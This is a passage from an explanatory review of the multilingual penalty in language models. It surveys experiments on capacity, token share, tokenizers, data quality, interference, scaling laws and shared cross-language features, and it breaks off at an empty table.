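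### An experiment in which the penalty changed sign

*MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a cleaner comparison, using models that match images with captions. It compares models trained on image–caption pairs from around the world, 44% of them with English captions, with English-only models of the same size. The test is ImageNet, in which the model has to identify what is in a photograph from a list of English labels. The paper reports results for two designs, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, the second about twice as large as the first.

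| Training data | Pairs seen in training | Accuracy of ViT-L/14 (%) | Accuracy of ViT-H/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 13 billion | 79.5 | 80.4 |
| Worldwide, same total | 13 billion | not reported | 79.5 |
| Worldwide, same amount of English | 29 billion | 78.8 | 81.3 |

Adding worldwide data to the same amount of English data made the smaller model worse at the English test and the larger model better. Two broader collections of English tests show the same pattern. On the collection with 26 tasks, the smaller model's score fell from 69.5 to 67.2, while the larger model's rose from 72.6 to 74.5. When the total amount of training data was held constant, the larger model also lost accuracy, because it saw less than half as many English captions.

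As one would expect from the *ATLAS* law, the penalty at fixed per-language data turns into a gain as the network grows. However, Chuang and colleagues fitted in the extra pairs by making each training batch 2.3 times larger, which could account for some of the larger model's gain. Their models learn by picking out the right caption for an image from all the captions in the batch, so a larger batch makes the exercise harder and may improve the model by itself. But the smaller model also had the larger batches and still got worse, so batch size alone doesn't explain why only the larger model improved.

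Chuang and colleagues describe ViT-H/14 as the point where the curse breaks. Two model sizes are too few to locate such a point, which probably depends on the amount of text and the number of languages. A language model also has to write text, which may take more capacity than matching captions to images, so we can't assume that this reversal would happen at the same size in language models.

### From loss to skills

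Because loss is an average, a small change in it could hide a larger change in a particular skill. Trott and Rivière (2026), in *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation*, tested one such skill, distinguishing the meanings of ambiguous words, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They compared 20 models trained on English or Spanish with four multilingual ones by how well each model's internal representations matched human judgments of how related two uses of a word are. Larger models did better, and multilingual models did worse than single-language models after adjusting for size.

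The models were older and mostly small, and Trott and Rivière didn't test whether the difference shrinks as models grow. Their result does show that a penalty can appear in a specific ability as well as in the average loss.

Teaching a skill in several languages does little harm to more recent models. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) further trained five pretrained models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, on two tasks: solving arithmetic word problems and calling software tools with the correct settings. They used 22 mixtures of up to ten languages, which gave 220 training runs. Each added language came with its own translated copy of the examples, so the other languages kept all of theirs.

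Only the smallest model clearly declined, and only on the tool-calling task, where its accuracy rose at first and then fell once the mixture had more than four or five languages. The larger models improved or stayed level. Adding a second language improved English accuracy in 75% of the comparisons, with a median gain of 3.4% in arithmetic and 0.9% in tool calling.

That fits the idea that interference is mainly a problem for small networks, but it is weaker evidence about storage than the number of runs might suggest. The models had already learned most of these languages in earlier training, and the added examples were translations of earlier ones. They had to learn one skill in several languages, which should take much less capacity than learning a new language from scratch. Dhaliwal and colleagues leave open what happens above 8 billion parameters.

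### What is known about the largest models

Measuring the penalty in a leading commercial model would require training a second model of the same size on a single language, and nobody has published such a comparison. The public evidence on these models comes from tests that compare their performance in different languages, which doesn't measure the penalty.

The broadest recent test of this kind is from Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026), in *INCLUDE-2.0*. They collected over 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages, mostly from exams, and translated each one into English. A model can then answer the same question in both versions. Some questions, such as those on mathematics or physics, have the same answer everywhere. These are the best guide to how well a model handles a language, because they don't depend on local knowledge. For five families of models with public weights,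 the gap on these questions was:

| Model family | Sizes compared (billions of parameters) | Lead of English, smaller model (points) | Lead of English, larger model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Aya Expanse | 8 and 32 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 and 27 | 9.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 8 and 32 | 9.6 | 7.3 |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 | 9.2 | 9.2 |

In four of the five families, the gap is smaller in the larger model. Romanou and colleagues nevertheless found no reliable evidence that the gap narrows with size among models with public weights. The gap is reversed in the most capable commercial models. GPT-5.5 answered 78.7% of these questions correctly in the original language and 76.0% in English, and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 81.1% and 75.5%. Translation errors may account for some of that difference.

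Even a gap of zero would not show that the penalty is zero, because a model that lost five points in every language, English included, would have no gap. A large gap can also have causes other than limited capacity, above all a lack of text, since more capacity doesn't help a model learn a language that is barely present in its training data. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) studied models that locate objects in images from descriptions in different languages, and measured how far the regions they picked out overlapped with those for the same description in English. In a larger model, the overlap increased for Arabic and Chinese but fell for Basque and Luxembourgish, and the average gap between high-resource and low-resource languages widened from 0.114 to 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1.

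The largest network in the *ATLAS* capacity experiment had 8.5 billion parameters, so an estimate for a model with hundreds of billions extends the law well beyond the measurements. Commercial models also differ from the measured ones because their training text is uneven and their developers train them further on particular skills. The evidence suggests that the penalty in loss is small at that scale, but nobody has measured it.

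## Is limited capacity the cause of the penalty?

Larger networks lose less performance when developers add languages, as capacity dilution predicts. This doesn't show that limited capacity is the cause, because larger networks also learn more from each token and may be less affected by noisy text. Adding languages usually changes several things besides each language's share of capacity. Each language may get fewer training tokens or a tokenizer that suits it badly. The added text may be of poor quality, and training on one language may undo some of what the network learned from another. Experiments that vary one of these factors and hold the rest fixed give some idea of how much each contributes.

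### Fewer tokens for each language

Foroutan and colleagues tested how having less training text affects a language, using models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters trained on English and 29 other languages. In one set of runs, they raised the share of English in steps while keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. Loss in the other languages hardly changed until English made up about 40% of the text, then began to rise. By the time English reached 90%, German had fallen from 6.6 billion tokens to 0.7 billion. When they added English without cutting the other languages' text, loss in those languages stayed level. The shortage of text therefore caused the rise in loss, with little or no effect from the presence of English itself.

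Experimenters can produce or remove a curse through choices of this kind. In *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) paired a theorem with an experiment on small, four-layer masked language models trained on up to 100 languages. They varied whether the total amount of text stayed at 500 million tokens or grew with each new language, whether the languages had equal amounts of text or roughly their natural proportions, and whether they tested every training language or the same ten high-resource languages throughout.

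They measured the loss and two properties of the embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents texts. One was whether texts close in meaning had similar embeddings within each language, judged against a strong English model. The other was whether a text's embedding lay closer to its translation than to other texts in that language. They counted a configuration as cursed if all the measures got worse as languages were added:

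| Total text | Text per language | Languages tested | Cursed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Equal | All | Yes |
| Fixed | Equal | Same ten | Yes |
| Fixed | Natural proportions | All | Yes |
| Fixed | Natural proportions | Same ten | No |
| Growing | Equal | All | No |
| Growing | Equal | Same ten | No |
| Growing | Natural proportions | All | Yes |
| Growing | Natural proportions | Same ten | No |

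In the four configurations without a curse, the tested languages kept all or most of their text. But in the second row, the text for each of the ten languages fell from 50 million tokens to 5 million as the set grew from ten languages to a hundred.

In the seventh row, by contrast, no language lost any text, but each added language had less text than the ones before it and lowered the average. An average over all languages can therefore fall even if no language gets worse, which is a good reason to test the same languages throughout.

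The experiment is a limited test of capacity. A configuration doesn't get the label if even one measure holds steady. The runs that followed the same ten languages started with all ten in the model, so they don't measure the penalty of going from one language to ten. Chang and colleagues compared each multilingual model with a single-language one and found a penalty in high-resource languages that had kept all their text. Having fewer tokens per language therefore explains much of the curse when total data is fixed, but not all of the curse in small models.

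### Tokenizers that suit some languages badly

Conneau and colleagues had suspected the shared vocabulary in 2019, when their widened model of a hundred languages failed to catch up. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues tested the tokenizer separately in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (2020). They trained new single-language models in pairs, one with a tokenizer built for the language and one with the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, an early Google model of about a hundred languages. They also gave multilingual BERT new tokenizers for particular languages. The test tasks included recognizing names, judging sentiment and answering questions.

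The dedicated tokenizer did better in 38 of 48 comparisons, and its largest deficit was only 0.8% in accuracy, on Turkish sentiment. Changing only the tokenizer improved multilingual BERT in 20 of 24 combinations of language and task.

These models are old, but the point still applies whenever the single-language model has its own tokenizer and the multilingual model uses a shared one. Part of the gap will come from the tokenizer, and adding parameters to the layers that process text wouldn't necessarily remove that part. But the tokenizer can't explain the penalty in Chang and colleagues' small models, because the target language kept its own tokenizer in those.

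### Poor text in the added languages

English web text is more plentiful than web text in other languages, and developers have put more work into filtering it. A bilingual model might do worse than an English one because half of its training text is of lower quality. Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues at Apple tested this with 1.3-billion-parameter models in *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025).

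The first comparison used ordinary web text in English and French. One model trained on English, one on French and one on both, all for the same number of steps, so the bilingual model had half as much text in each language as the corresponding single-language model. On six English tests of common sense and general knowledge, the bilingual model averaged 53.5% and the English-only model 56.3%. On the French versions of the tests, the bilingual model averaged 49.6% and the French-only model 49.0%.

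To make the two languages equal in quality, Seto and colleagues then used English text and its French translation. For good text, they used FineWeb-Edu, which consists of web pages filtered for educational value. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Pretraining Using a Large Corpus Machine-Translated from a Single Source Language*, had already translated part of it into French, German and Spanish with a language model. For poorer text, Seto and colleagues used the ordinary web pages and translated them too.

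After 200,000 training steps, or about 200 billion tokens, the bilingual model trained on good text was within 1% of the English-only model trained on good text. An English-only model trained half on good text and half on ordinary text was also within 1%. A bilingual model trained on a mix of the two was about 2% behind. The models trained entirely on ordinary text did considerably worse, whatever the language.

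After only 30,000 steps, the bilingual model and the English-only model with text of mixed quality were both 2% to 2.5% behind the leading model. Each had been trained on half as much good English text as the leading model, and it made little difference whether French translations or ordinary English pages had replaced the rest. The gap therefore seems to come from a shortage of good English text. It also shrank with further training, whereas a model short of capacity should fall further behind as it has more to store.

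Using translated text also means the second language takes unusually little capacity to learn. The model has to learn French vocabulary and grammar, but the French pages contain the same kinds of facts as the English ones. Text written by French speakers would add more new material, about French schools, politicians and football clubs, and could leave less capacity for English. The experiment shows that a model of this size can learn a second language with almost no penalty when the text in that language adds little new knowledge.

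DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, goes further in *ÜberWeb* (Carranza, Mentzer, Monti and colleagues, 2026) and blames the curse entirely on data quality. The researchers trained 3-billion-parameter models on 60 billion tokens, half in English and half in one of 13 other languages. They compared text from public collections with text that the company had also curated by filtering and selecting documents and having language models rewrite some of them. The public collections had already been filtered a good deal, so the baseline was not raw web text.

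Curating only the English half raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9% over the baseline. Scores rose in every language except Bengali, with larger gains in languages closer to English. With English already curated, curating the other language raised English scores by another 1.2%. Curating both halves raised scores in the other language by 16.9%.

These results are useful evidence about transfer, but they don't measure the multilingual penalty. All the models compared were the same size and were trained on two languages and the same number of tokens, with no single-language model as a baseline. Better text improved them, but it would probably improve a single-language model too. Carranza and colleagues also trained models of 3 and 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, with less than 8% of the text in the 13 languages. These models matched rivals trained with 4 to 10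 times as much computation. The rivals differed in much besides data quality, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause either.

Poor data and limited capacity can overlap as causes of the penalty. A network trained on garbled pages and repeated advertising uses some of its parameters to predict them, and better text would free those parameters for something useful. Separating the two causes would require varying both text quality and network size to see whether poor text does less harm in a bigger network.

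### From 25 languages to 400

The largest test of how the number of languages affects models with billions of parameters is another experiment by Foroutan and colleagues. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. English always supplied 40 billion of those tokens, while the number of other languages rose from 25 to 50, 100, 200 and 400. All the models used the same tokenizer.

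The researchers divided the remaining 60 billion tokens in two ways. Under the natural distribution, each language's share was proportional to the amount of text available. Under temperature sampling, which gives rare languages more than their natural share, it was proportional to that amount raised to the power 1/3.3. If German has a thousand times as much text as some small language, the model then reads only about eight times as much German. The English results were:

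| Other languages | Loss, natural distribution | Loss, rare languages oversampled | Test score, natural distribution (%) | Test score, rare languages oversampled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

Under the natural distribution, English loss was the same with 400 languages as with 25. This shows that the number of languages does no harm by itself, but it isn't strong evidence against the curse, because the new languages added very little text. The 300 rarest languages together supplied about 100 million tokens, or 0.1% of the training text, and the 25 largest still had 55 of their original 60 billion tokens.

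Oversampling gave the added languages much more weight. With 400 languages, the 25 largest had only 22 billion tokens, and the other 375 had 38 billion. English loss rose steadily, by 0.032 (1.2%) in total. English had the same 40 billion tokens and the same tokenizer in every run, so neither can have caused the increase.

Limited capacity could explain the rise, and so could noise in the text of small languages, much of which is badly sorted or badly extracted from web pages. The models also trained on less German, Dutch and French text, which may have been helping them with English. Foroutan and colleagues found signs of such help in a separate experiment, where models trained on 1,834 languages but not on English. The models' loss on English text fell when the 25 largest languages got a bigger share of the training.

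The test scores are less informative. The differences within each column are smaller than the stated margin of error of about 1.9 points. Scores under the two distributions differ by about seven points, even at 25 languages, where the English losses are almost equal. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the better results under the natural distribution to transfer from related languages, but that transfer should also have lowered the loss. It is therefore safer to compare scores down a column than across a row.

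For the other languages, too, loss was stable under the natural distribution but rose under oversampling, by up to about 0.1 as the number of languages grew from 25 to 400. This rise is unsurprising, since the largest of these languages had lost almost two thirds of their text.

Foroutan and colleagues therefore added a control that kept the amount of data per language fixed. When they went from 25 languages to 50, they kept all the tokens for the first 25 and added more for the new ones, and they did the same at each later step. With oversampling, the first step raised the total from 100 billion tokens to about 150 billion. Loss again stayed level under the natural distribution. Under oversampling it still rose, but by less than before, so having less text per language explained only part of the original rise.

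The control matches the amount of text only between neighbouring runs. The 25 largest languages had 60 billion tokens in the comparison of 25 languages with 50, but only 25 billion in the comparison of 200 with 400. No language kept the same amount of text all the way from 25 languages to 400, so the small rises at each step can't simply be added up.

Foroutan and colleagues explain the penalty differently depending on how the languages are sampled. Under the natural distribution, they blame a "curse of capacity", meaning that a model can learn from only so many tokens, in any language, before more text stops helping or starts to hurt. When small languages are oversampled, they blame a "curse of data quality", because the model trains on more noisy text from those languages.

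Both diagnoses are plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish either. There was hardly any decline under the natural distribution, so there was little for limited capacity to explain. All the models in this comparison had 3 billion parameters, so it can't show whether oversampling would have harmed a larger model less. The researchers also didn't repeat the runs with cleaned text for the small languages, which would have tested the second diagnosis directly.

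### Languages that pull the parameters in different directions

Training adjusts the parameters after each batch of text. If a French batch pushes a parameter up and a Thai batch pushes it down, the two changes partly cancel. A network with enough capacity for both languages might therefore still end up worse at each, because training never finds parameter values that work well for both. This differs from capacity dilution, in which no such values exist.

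*On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models* (Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov, 2020), an early study of such interference, found that it harmed low-resource languages too, although researchers had thought of it as a problem for high-resource ones. The study also found that some parameters in supposedly shared networks served particular languages, and named this as a possible cause. Adding layers for each language, and training them to make the shared part of the network work better for all languages, reduced the interference. But this remedy changed the training method and added parameters, so its success fits both explanations.

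If conflicting updates were the main problem, the order in which a model meets its languages might matter. Foroutan and colleagues tested four orders on 3-billion-parameter models. The first model trained on all the languages from the start. The second spent the first quarter of its training on English alone, and the third spent that quarter on English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian. The fourth began with English, added Arabic, Chinese and Russian a quarter of the way through, and added the remaining languages at the halfway point.

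Each time training added new languages, loss in the earlier ones jumped and then recovered. This pattern is typical of conflicting updates and shows that the new languages were overwriting something. By the end, however, all four models had about the same loss in the languages other than English. English loss was lower in the models trained on more English, which Foroutan and colleagues attribute to the amount of text.

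They conclude that interference comes from the network's fixed capacity, since changing the order didn't reduce it. This goes a little too far, because every model spent at least the last half of its training on the full mixture, so any conflicts in that mixture would have affected all four models. The result shows that early conflicts do no lasting damage, at least when the model keeps training on the older languages.

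### Twelve languages in a very small model

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (Rahbar, 2026) shows a far steeper decline in a network of only 1.49 million parameters. The network worked letter by letter to rewrite informal spellings in standard form, such as "tmrw" as "tomorrow". Rahbar trained it from scratch 390 times on random sets of one to twelve languages and tested it on each language in the set.

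The score is the fraction of the needed corrections that a model achieves after subtracting the errors it introduces:

score = (accuracy − accuracy of changing nothing)/(1 − accuracy of changing nothing)

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that does no better than leaving the text unchanged scores 0. The average score over ten languages was 0.312 for single-language models, 0.316 for two-language models and 0.191 for the twelve-language model, about 40% below the peak. English fell from 0.384 to 0.088. The other two languages, Spanish and Italian, scored below zero in every set, and Rahbar left them out of the average. They had the fewest examples of words that needed changing, and unlike the rest, they scored clearly higher in the twelve-language model than in single-language models.

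In those runs, each language added its own training examples. Rahbar then repeated the experiment with the total number of examples capped, and the decline grew to about 52%. He concludes that data volume does not cause the decline. The larger decline under the cap suggests that volume has some effect, but the decline was still large without the cap.

A language could keep its examples and still get a smaller share of the training. Rahbar stopped every run after at most 8,000 steps of 256 tokens, or about 2 million tokens. That let a model trained only on English go through its 35,000 examples up to 58 times, while a model trained on all twelve languages could go through its 288,000 examples only about seven times. Some of the 40% may therefore come from shorter training on each language, and a longer run might have recovered it.

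Rahbar acknowledges that the design can't separate the effects of fewer parameters per language, less training on each language and interference between languages. He uses "capacity" to refer to all three. He also tested only one model size, 1.49 million parameters. That could easily be too small for twelve languages, but the experiment doesn't show that more parameters would have helped.

### How much is left for capacity to explain?

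The best evidence for capacity as a cause still comes from the small models of Chang and colleagues. Adding text in other languages made the models worse at the target language, even though its own text and tokenizer stayed the same, and the penalty was smaller in larger networks. The added text was the same at every size, so its quality can't explain the difference unless larger networks are better at ignoring noise. Conflicting updates remain a possible cause, because a larger network also has more room to keep languages apart. Ruling them out would require improving the training method without adding parameters and finding that the penalty remained.

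In models with a billion or more parameters, the penalties are small, but the experiments are less complete. Foroutan and colleagues started with English and 25 other languages, so their results don't include any penalty those 25 had already caused. Seto and colleagues had a single-language baseline, but their text in the second language was translated from the first. Neither experiment repeats the conditions of the small-model study in a larger model.

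The small penalties also look bigger when expressed as lost text, as Chang and colleagues did with theirs. Suppose that limited text accounts for between 0.5 and 1 of the English loss of 2.7, and that this part shrinks with more text at the rate in the law of Longpre and colleagues. Then the rise of 0.032 in English loss would be equivalent to losing between a fifth and a third of the English text. Both assumptions are loose, but the estimate shows that a 1% rise in loss isn't necessarily negligible.

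The larger networks may also have had more unused capacity. Foroutan and colleagues trained their 3-billion-parameter models on about 33 tokens per parameter. In the small-model study, the runs with the most text used about 65 tokens per parameter in the largest networks and 345 in the smallest, where the penalty was worst. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on the most English had about 200 tokens per parameter, and its performance in other languages hardly declined.

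Companies now train small models far beyond any of these levels. Carranza and colleagues list Liquid AI's LFM-2.5, which has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 28 trillion tokens, or about 23,000 per parameter. If capacity limits how many languages a modern network can hold, the limit should show up first in models like that one, but none of these experiments trained a model on close to that many tokens per parameter.

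## Why do two languages need less than twice the capacity?

Much of what a language model learns is the same in every language. Water boils at the same temperature in English and French text, and long division follows the same steps. If a network stores this shared knowledge once for every language, adding French requires storing only French vocabulary, grammar and spelling, and whatever French speakers write about that English speakers don't. This would explain why, under the scaling law that Longpre and colleagues fitted, a model needs only 18% more parameters to cover twice as many languages.

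### How much of the network does each language get?

One way to measure sharing is to find how large a single-language network must be to match a shared one. *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2023) did this with over 200 translation networks of between 20 million and 1 billion parameters. The networks translated from English into German and Chinese, from English into German and French, or from German and Chinese into English. Each language pair had at least 600 million sentences of training text, and training continued until the networks had almost stopped improving, so the main limit on quality was the size of the network. Few experiments on general language models isolate capacity this well.

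The researchers varied p, the share of training examples that came from a given language pair. The loss for that pair followed the formula

loss = L∞ + β_p/N^α

N is the number of parameters and L∞ is the irreducible loss, as in the law of Longpre and colleagues. A smaller share made the fitted constant β_p larger but left L∞ and the exponent α about the same.

Fernandes and colleagues define a pair's effective number of parameters as the size of a network, trained only on that pair, that would reach the same loss. Dividing this by the size of the shared network gives the pair's effective fraction, f. Since the two losses are equal, β_p/N^α = β_1/(fN)^α, and therefore

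f(p) = (β_1/β_p)^(1/α)

N cancels out, so a pair's fraction is the same in a small network as in a large one. Suppose a network of 400 million parameters, trained equally on German and Chinese, performs as well on German as a German-only network of 240 million. The fraction for German is then 0.6. If the fraction for Chinese is also 0.6, the two add up to 1.2, and sharing has the same effect as adding 80 million parameters. Under strict capacity dilution, the fractions would add up to one.

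The curve that Fernandes and colleagues fitted to the fractions is

f(p) = p + c₁·p^c₂·(1 − p)^c₃

The first term divides the network in strict proportion to training, so a language pair with 30% of the training gets 30% of the network. The second term is the bonus from sharing, which disappears when one pair has all the training. The curve is plotted without its three constants, but the plots show a clear difference between the two directions of translation.

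For translation from English, the bonus was small. A pair with share p did about as well as it would have in its own network of size pN, so the two fractions added up to about one. German and French shared a network no better than German and Chinese did, even though French is much closer to German. For translation into English, the fractions added up to clearly more than one. Curves fitted to networks with two target languages predicted the results for networks with three.

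Languages with a small share of the training gained the most in relative terms. With 5% of the training, the effective fraction was over 15% for translation from English and over 30% for translation into English. These figures are less certain than the rest because the largest networks had not finished learning from such a small share, so Fernandes and colleagues extrapolated their final performance.

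In translation from English, two languages did need about twice the capacity, perhaps because a translation network has little to share. The input sentence already supplies the meaning, and most of the work is expressing it in correct German or Chinese, where the two languages have least in common. When the output is always English, the network only has to learn to write one language. Fernandes and colleagues leave open whether this explains the gain in that direction, or whether networks share capacity more easily when reading several languages than when writing them.

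A general language model has more to share between languages, because it has to supply facts and reasoning itself. Under Longpre and colleagues' scaling law, adding a second language raises the capacity term as much as losing about 15% of the parameters would. Each language therefore has an effective fraction of roughly 0.85, and the two fractions add up to about 1.7.

### A law based on shares of the training text

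He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, also related loss to a language's share of the training, but in general language models. They trained over 100 models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 23 languages, which they grouped into five families. For each family, the law is

loss = (E + A/N^α + B/D^β)·p^(−γ)

D is the total number of training tokens, p is the family's share of them, and the other letters are fitted constants. Halving a family's share multiplies its loss by 2^γ. The exponent γ ranged from 0.068 for Germanic languages to 0.131 for the languages of India, so halving the share raised the loss by 5% to 10%.

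The exponent γ doesn't measure capacity in the way f does, because the total amount of text was fixed, so a family with half the share also had half the text. That may be why γ did not change with model size. When all five families had equal shares, their losses were 14% to 26% above those of single-family models at 85 million parameters, and 13% to 27% above at 1.2 billion. Longpre and colleagues did find a smaller penalty in larger models with fixed total data, but they tested a much wider range of sizes.

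The law also can't be right for very large models. Under it, p^(−γ) multiplies the irreducible loss E, so a model with unlimited parameters and text would still be worse at French if half its training were in German. Fernandes and colleagues found instead that the share of training did not affect the irreducible loss.

He et al. proposed that the loss on a language family depends only on that family's share of the training data, regardless of which other families make up the rest. To test this, they held Romance languages at 20% or 50% of the data and replaced Germanic text with Slavic text. The loss on Romance languages barely changed. When they instead grouped languages at random, so that both groups contained languages of India, one group's loss fell as the other's share rose. They concluded that most transfer happens between languages in the same family.

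The swap shows only that Germanic and Slavic text are about equally useful for learning Romance languages, which could mean that both help or that neither does. *ShapleyLaw* (2026) also gives a counterexample with Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, which belong to three different families. Two models of 684 million parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens but with different mixtures of these languages, had significantly different losses on Chinese.

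### Concepts that a network stores once

Researchers can also look inside a network for sharing between languages. In March 2025, Anthropic published a study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku on the Transformer Circuits Thread website. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to one thing, such as the idea of smallness, and then traced which features led to the model's answer.

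In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, features for smallness and for opposites activated features for largeness. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt and led the model to the word for "large" in that language. Of the 27 features the researchers had classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 strongly influenced the answer in all three.

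The researchers tested what these features do by changing them. They suppressed the features for opposites and activated features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language. Replacing the features for smallness with those for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language, and replacing the features for the prompt's language changed the language of the answer. The model could therefore use one stored idea of oppositeness with any adjective and in any of the three languages. The synonym experiment required activating the features at six times their normal strength, so it is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they contribute in ordinary use.

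The researchers also compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last ones. This makes sense if early layers turn words into concepts and late layers turn concepts back into words. English was still the model's default output language.

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) found the same arrangement in much smaller models, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters. It appeared whether English made up 90% or 20% of the training text, and also in a model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese with no English. It was absent from a model with only four layers, perhaps because four layers were too few for separate stages. Arabic required extra processing because the tokenizer often split words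 into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble before the model could use their meaning.

Sharing doesn't depend on having translations in the training text. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared models trained on Finnish and English with different amounts of translated text. In the layers with the most sharing, close to 60% of the neurons (the network's individual units) responded to both languages alike, and adding translations did not notably change that figure.

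### Grammar, and the parts that stay separate

Networks also share some grammar across languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied three constructions in 15 languages, including subject-verb agreement. In one language, they found a direction in the model's internal activity that controlled whether it predicted "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "the man near the cabinet". When they changed the activity along that direction while the model processed another language, its predictions shifted towards the corresponding verb form, far more than in control experiments. The effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar.

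*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) examined agreement in 29 languages and five model families. It also found that models reuse part of the same machinery for different languages, mostly those whose verbs change form with the subject. A language should therefore need less new capacity if its grammar resembles one the model has already learned.

*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) counted the neurons that matter for each of six languages in 20 models of up to 9 billion parameters. A neuron counted if removing it significantly changed the model's output for every text tried in that language. About 0.3% of all neurons met this test in all six languages, and roughly another 0.3% met it for a given language but not for all the others.

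The test finds neurons that are individually important, but a network can spread most of what it stores over many neurons, none of which matters much alone, so the 0.3% figure doesn't show how much of the network a language takes up. Counts of language-specific neurons also vary a great deal between languages. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found 681 neurons specific to Chinese in Llama 3.1 and 1,492 specific to Tibetan, most of them in later layers. In *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025), English had the fewest of any language, though it surely doesn't take the least capacity to learn. More likely, these models also use their English neurons for other languages, so the method doesn't count them as specific to English.

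### Does sharing increase with model size?

Most measurements suggest that larger models share more between languages. In its summary of the Haiku study, Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was largest for pairs with different scripts, such as English and Chinese. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) tested Google's Gemma models on Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. From the smallest model (270 million parameters) to the largest (27 billion), the similarity between a sentence's representations in the two scripts rose from 0.50 to 0.65, while the similarity between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) found that larger models were also better at using in one language what they had learned in another, although the gains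 diminished with size.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) is the broadest comparison, applying four measures of sharing to 21 models of 125 million to 14 billion parameters. One measures how often the closest neighbours of a token's representation belong to other languages, on a scale from 0 for complete separation to 1 for complete sharing. In the BLOOM family, it rose from 0.25 at 560 million parameters to 0.40 at 7.1 billion. Larger models also shared more in most of the other families.

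Holmström and colleagues also found that the measures often give conflicting results. A second measure gave 0.79 for the largest BLOOM model and 0.03 for XGLM-4.5B, another multilingual model, though the two were almost equally good at applying a task learned in English to other languages. The measure based on neighbours was the only one still linked to this ability after controlling for model size and family, so its results deserve the most weight.

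An older idea predicts the opposite trend. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) suggest that networks share representations across languages because they lack the room to store each concept separately in every language. They followed BLOOM through training and saw separate representations gradually merge. Early on, a simple classifier could identify a text's language from the activity in any layer. By the end, its accuracy in the first layer of the smaller model had dropped to 57%, and many of the same neurons responded to the same concept in different languages.

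If models shared between languages mainly because they lacked room, larger models should share less. Boguraev and colleagues expected this but found no significant effect of size among their four models, which ranged from 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), models that had each learned a single language arranged concepts in partly similar ways, even though no second language was competing for room. The similarity grew as they trained on more text. People write about much the same world in every language, so a model that learns any language well probably ends up with a similar arrangement of concepts, which a multilingual model can use for all its languages.

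Better training also leads languages to share more neurons, even when the model stays the same size. Chen and colleagues found that the ratio of shared to single-language neurons rose with each generation of Alibaba's roughly 7-billion-parameter Qwen models.

Larger networks share more between languages, which should raise each language's effective fraction. But Fernandes and colleagues found the same fractions at every size up to a billion parameters, and Longpre and colleagues built a constant fraction into their law. The extra sharing may save few parameters, or the laws may be too simple to capture the saving. None of the studies of features and neurons measured how many parameters sharing saves.

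### How many dimensions do 7,000 languages need?

Bafna and colleagues (2026) addressed this question with a theorem about the number of dimensions in an embedding, which is the length of its list of numbers. They compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Bafna and colleagues set three conditions for a perfect multilingual space. Within each language, the similarities between concepts must rank in the same order as in a good reference space, so if "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "bark" in English, "Hund" must be closer to "Katze" than to "bellen" in German. Every word must be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept. Finally, no two words may occupy the same point, or the model could not distinguish "dog" from "Hund".

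To build such a space, they take a list of numbers for the concept and attach a short list for the language. "Dog" and "Hund" have the same concept part and different language parts. If both parts have the same length as vectors, the similarity between two words is the average of the similarities of their parts:

similarity = (similarity of concepts + similarity of languages)/2

Suppose the concepts of dog and cat have a similarity of 0.8, and the language vectors of English and German have a similarity of 0.95. Then:

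| Words | Concept part | Language part | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
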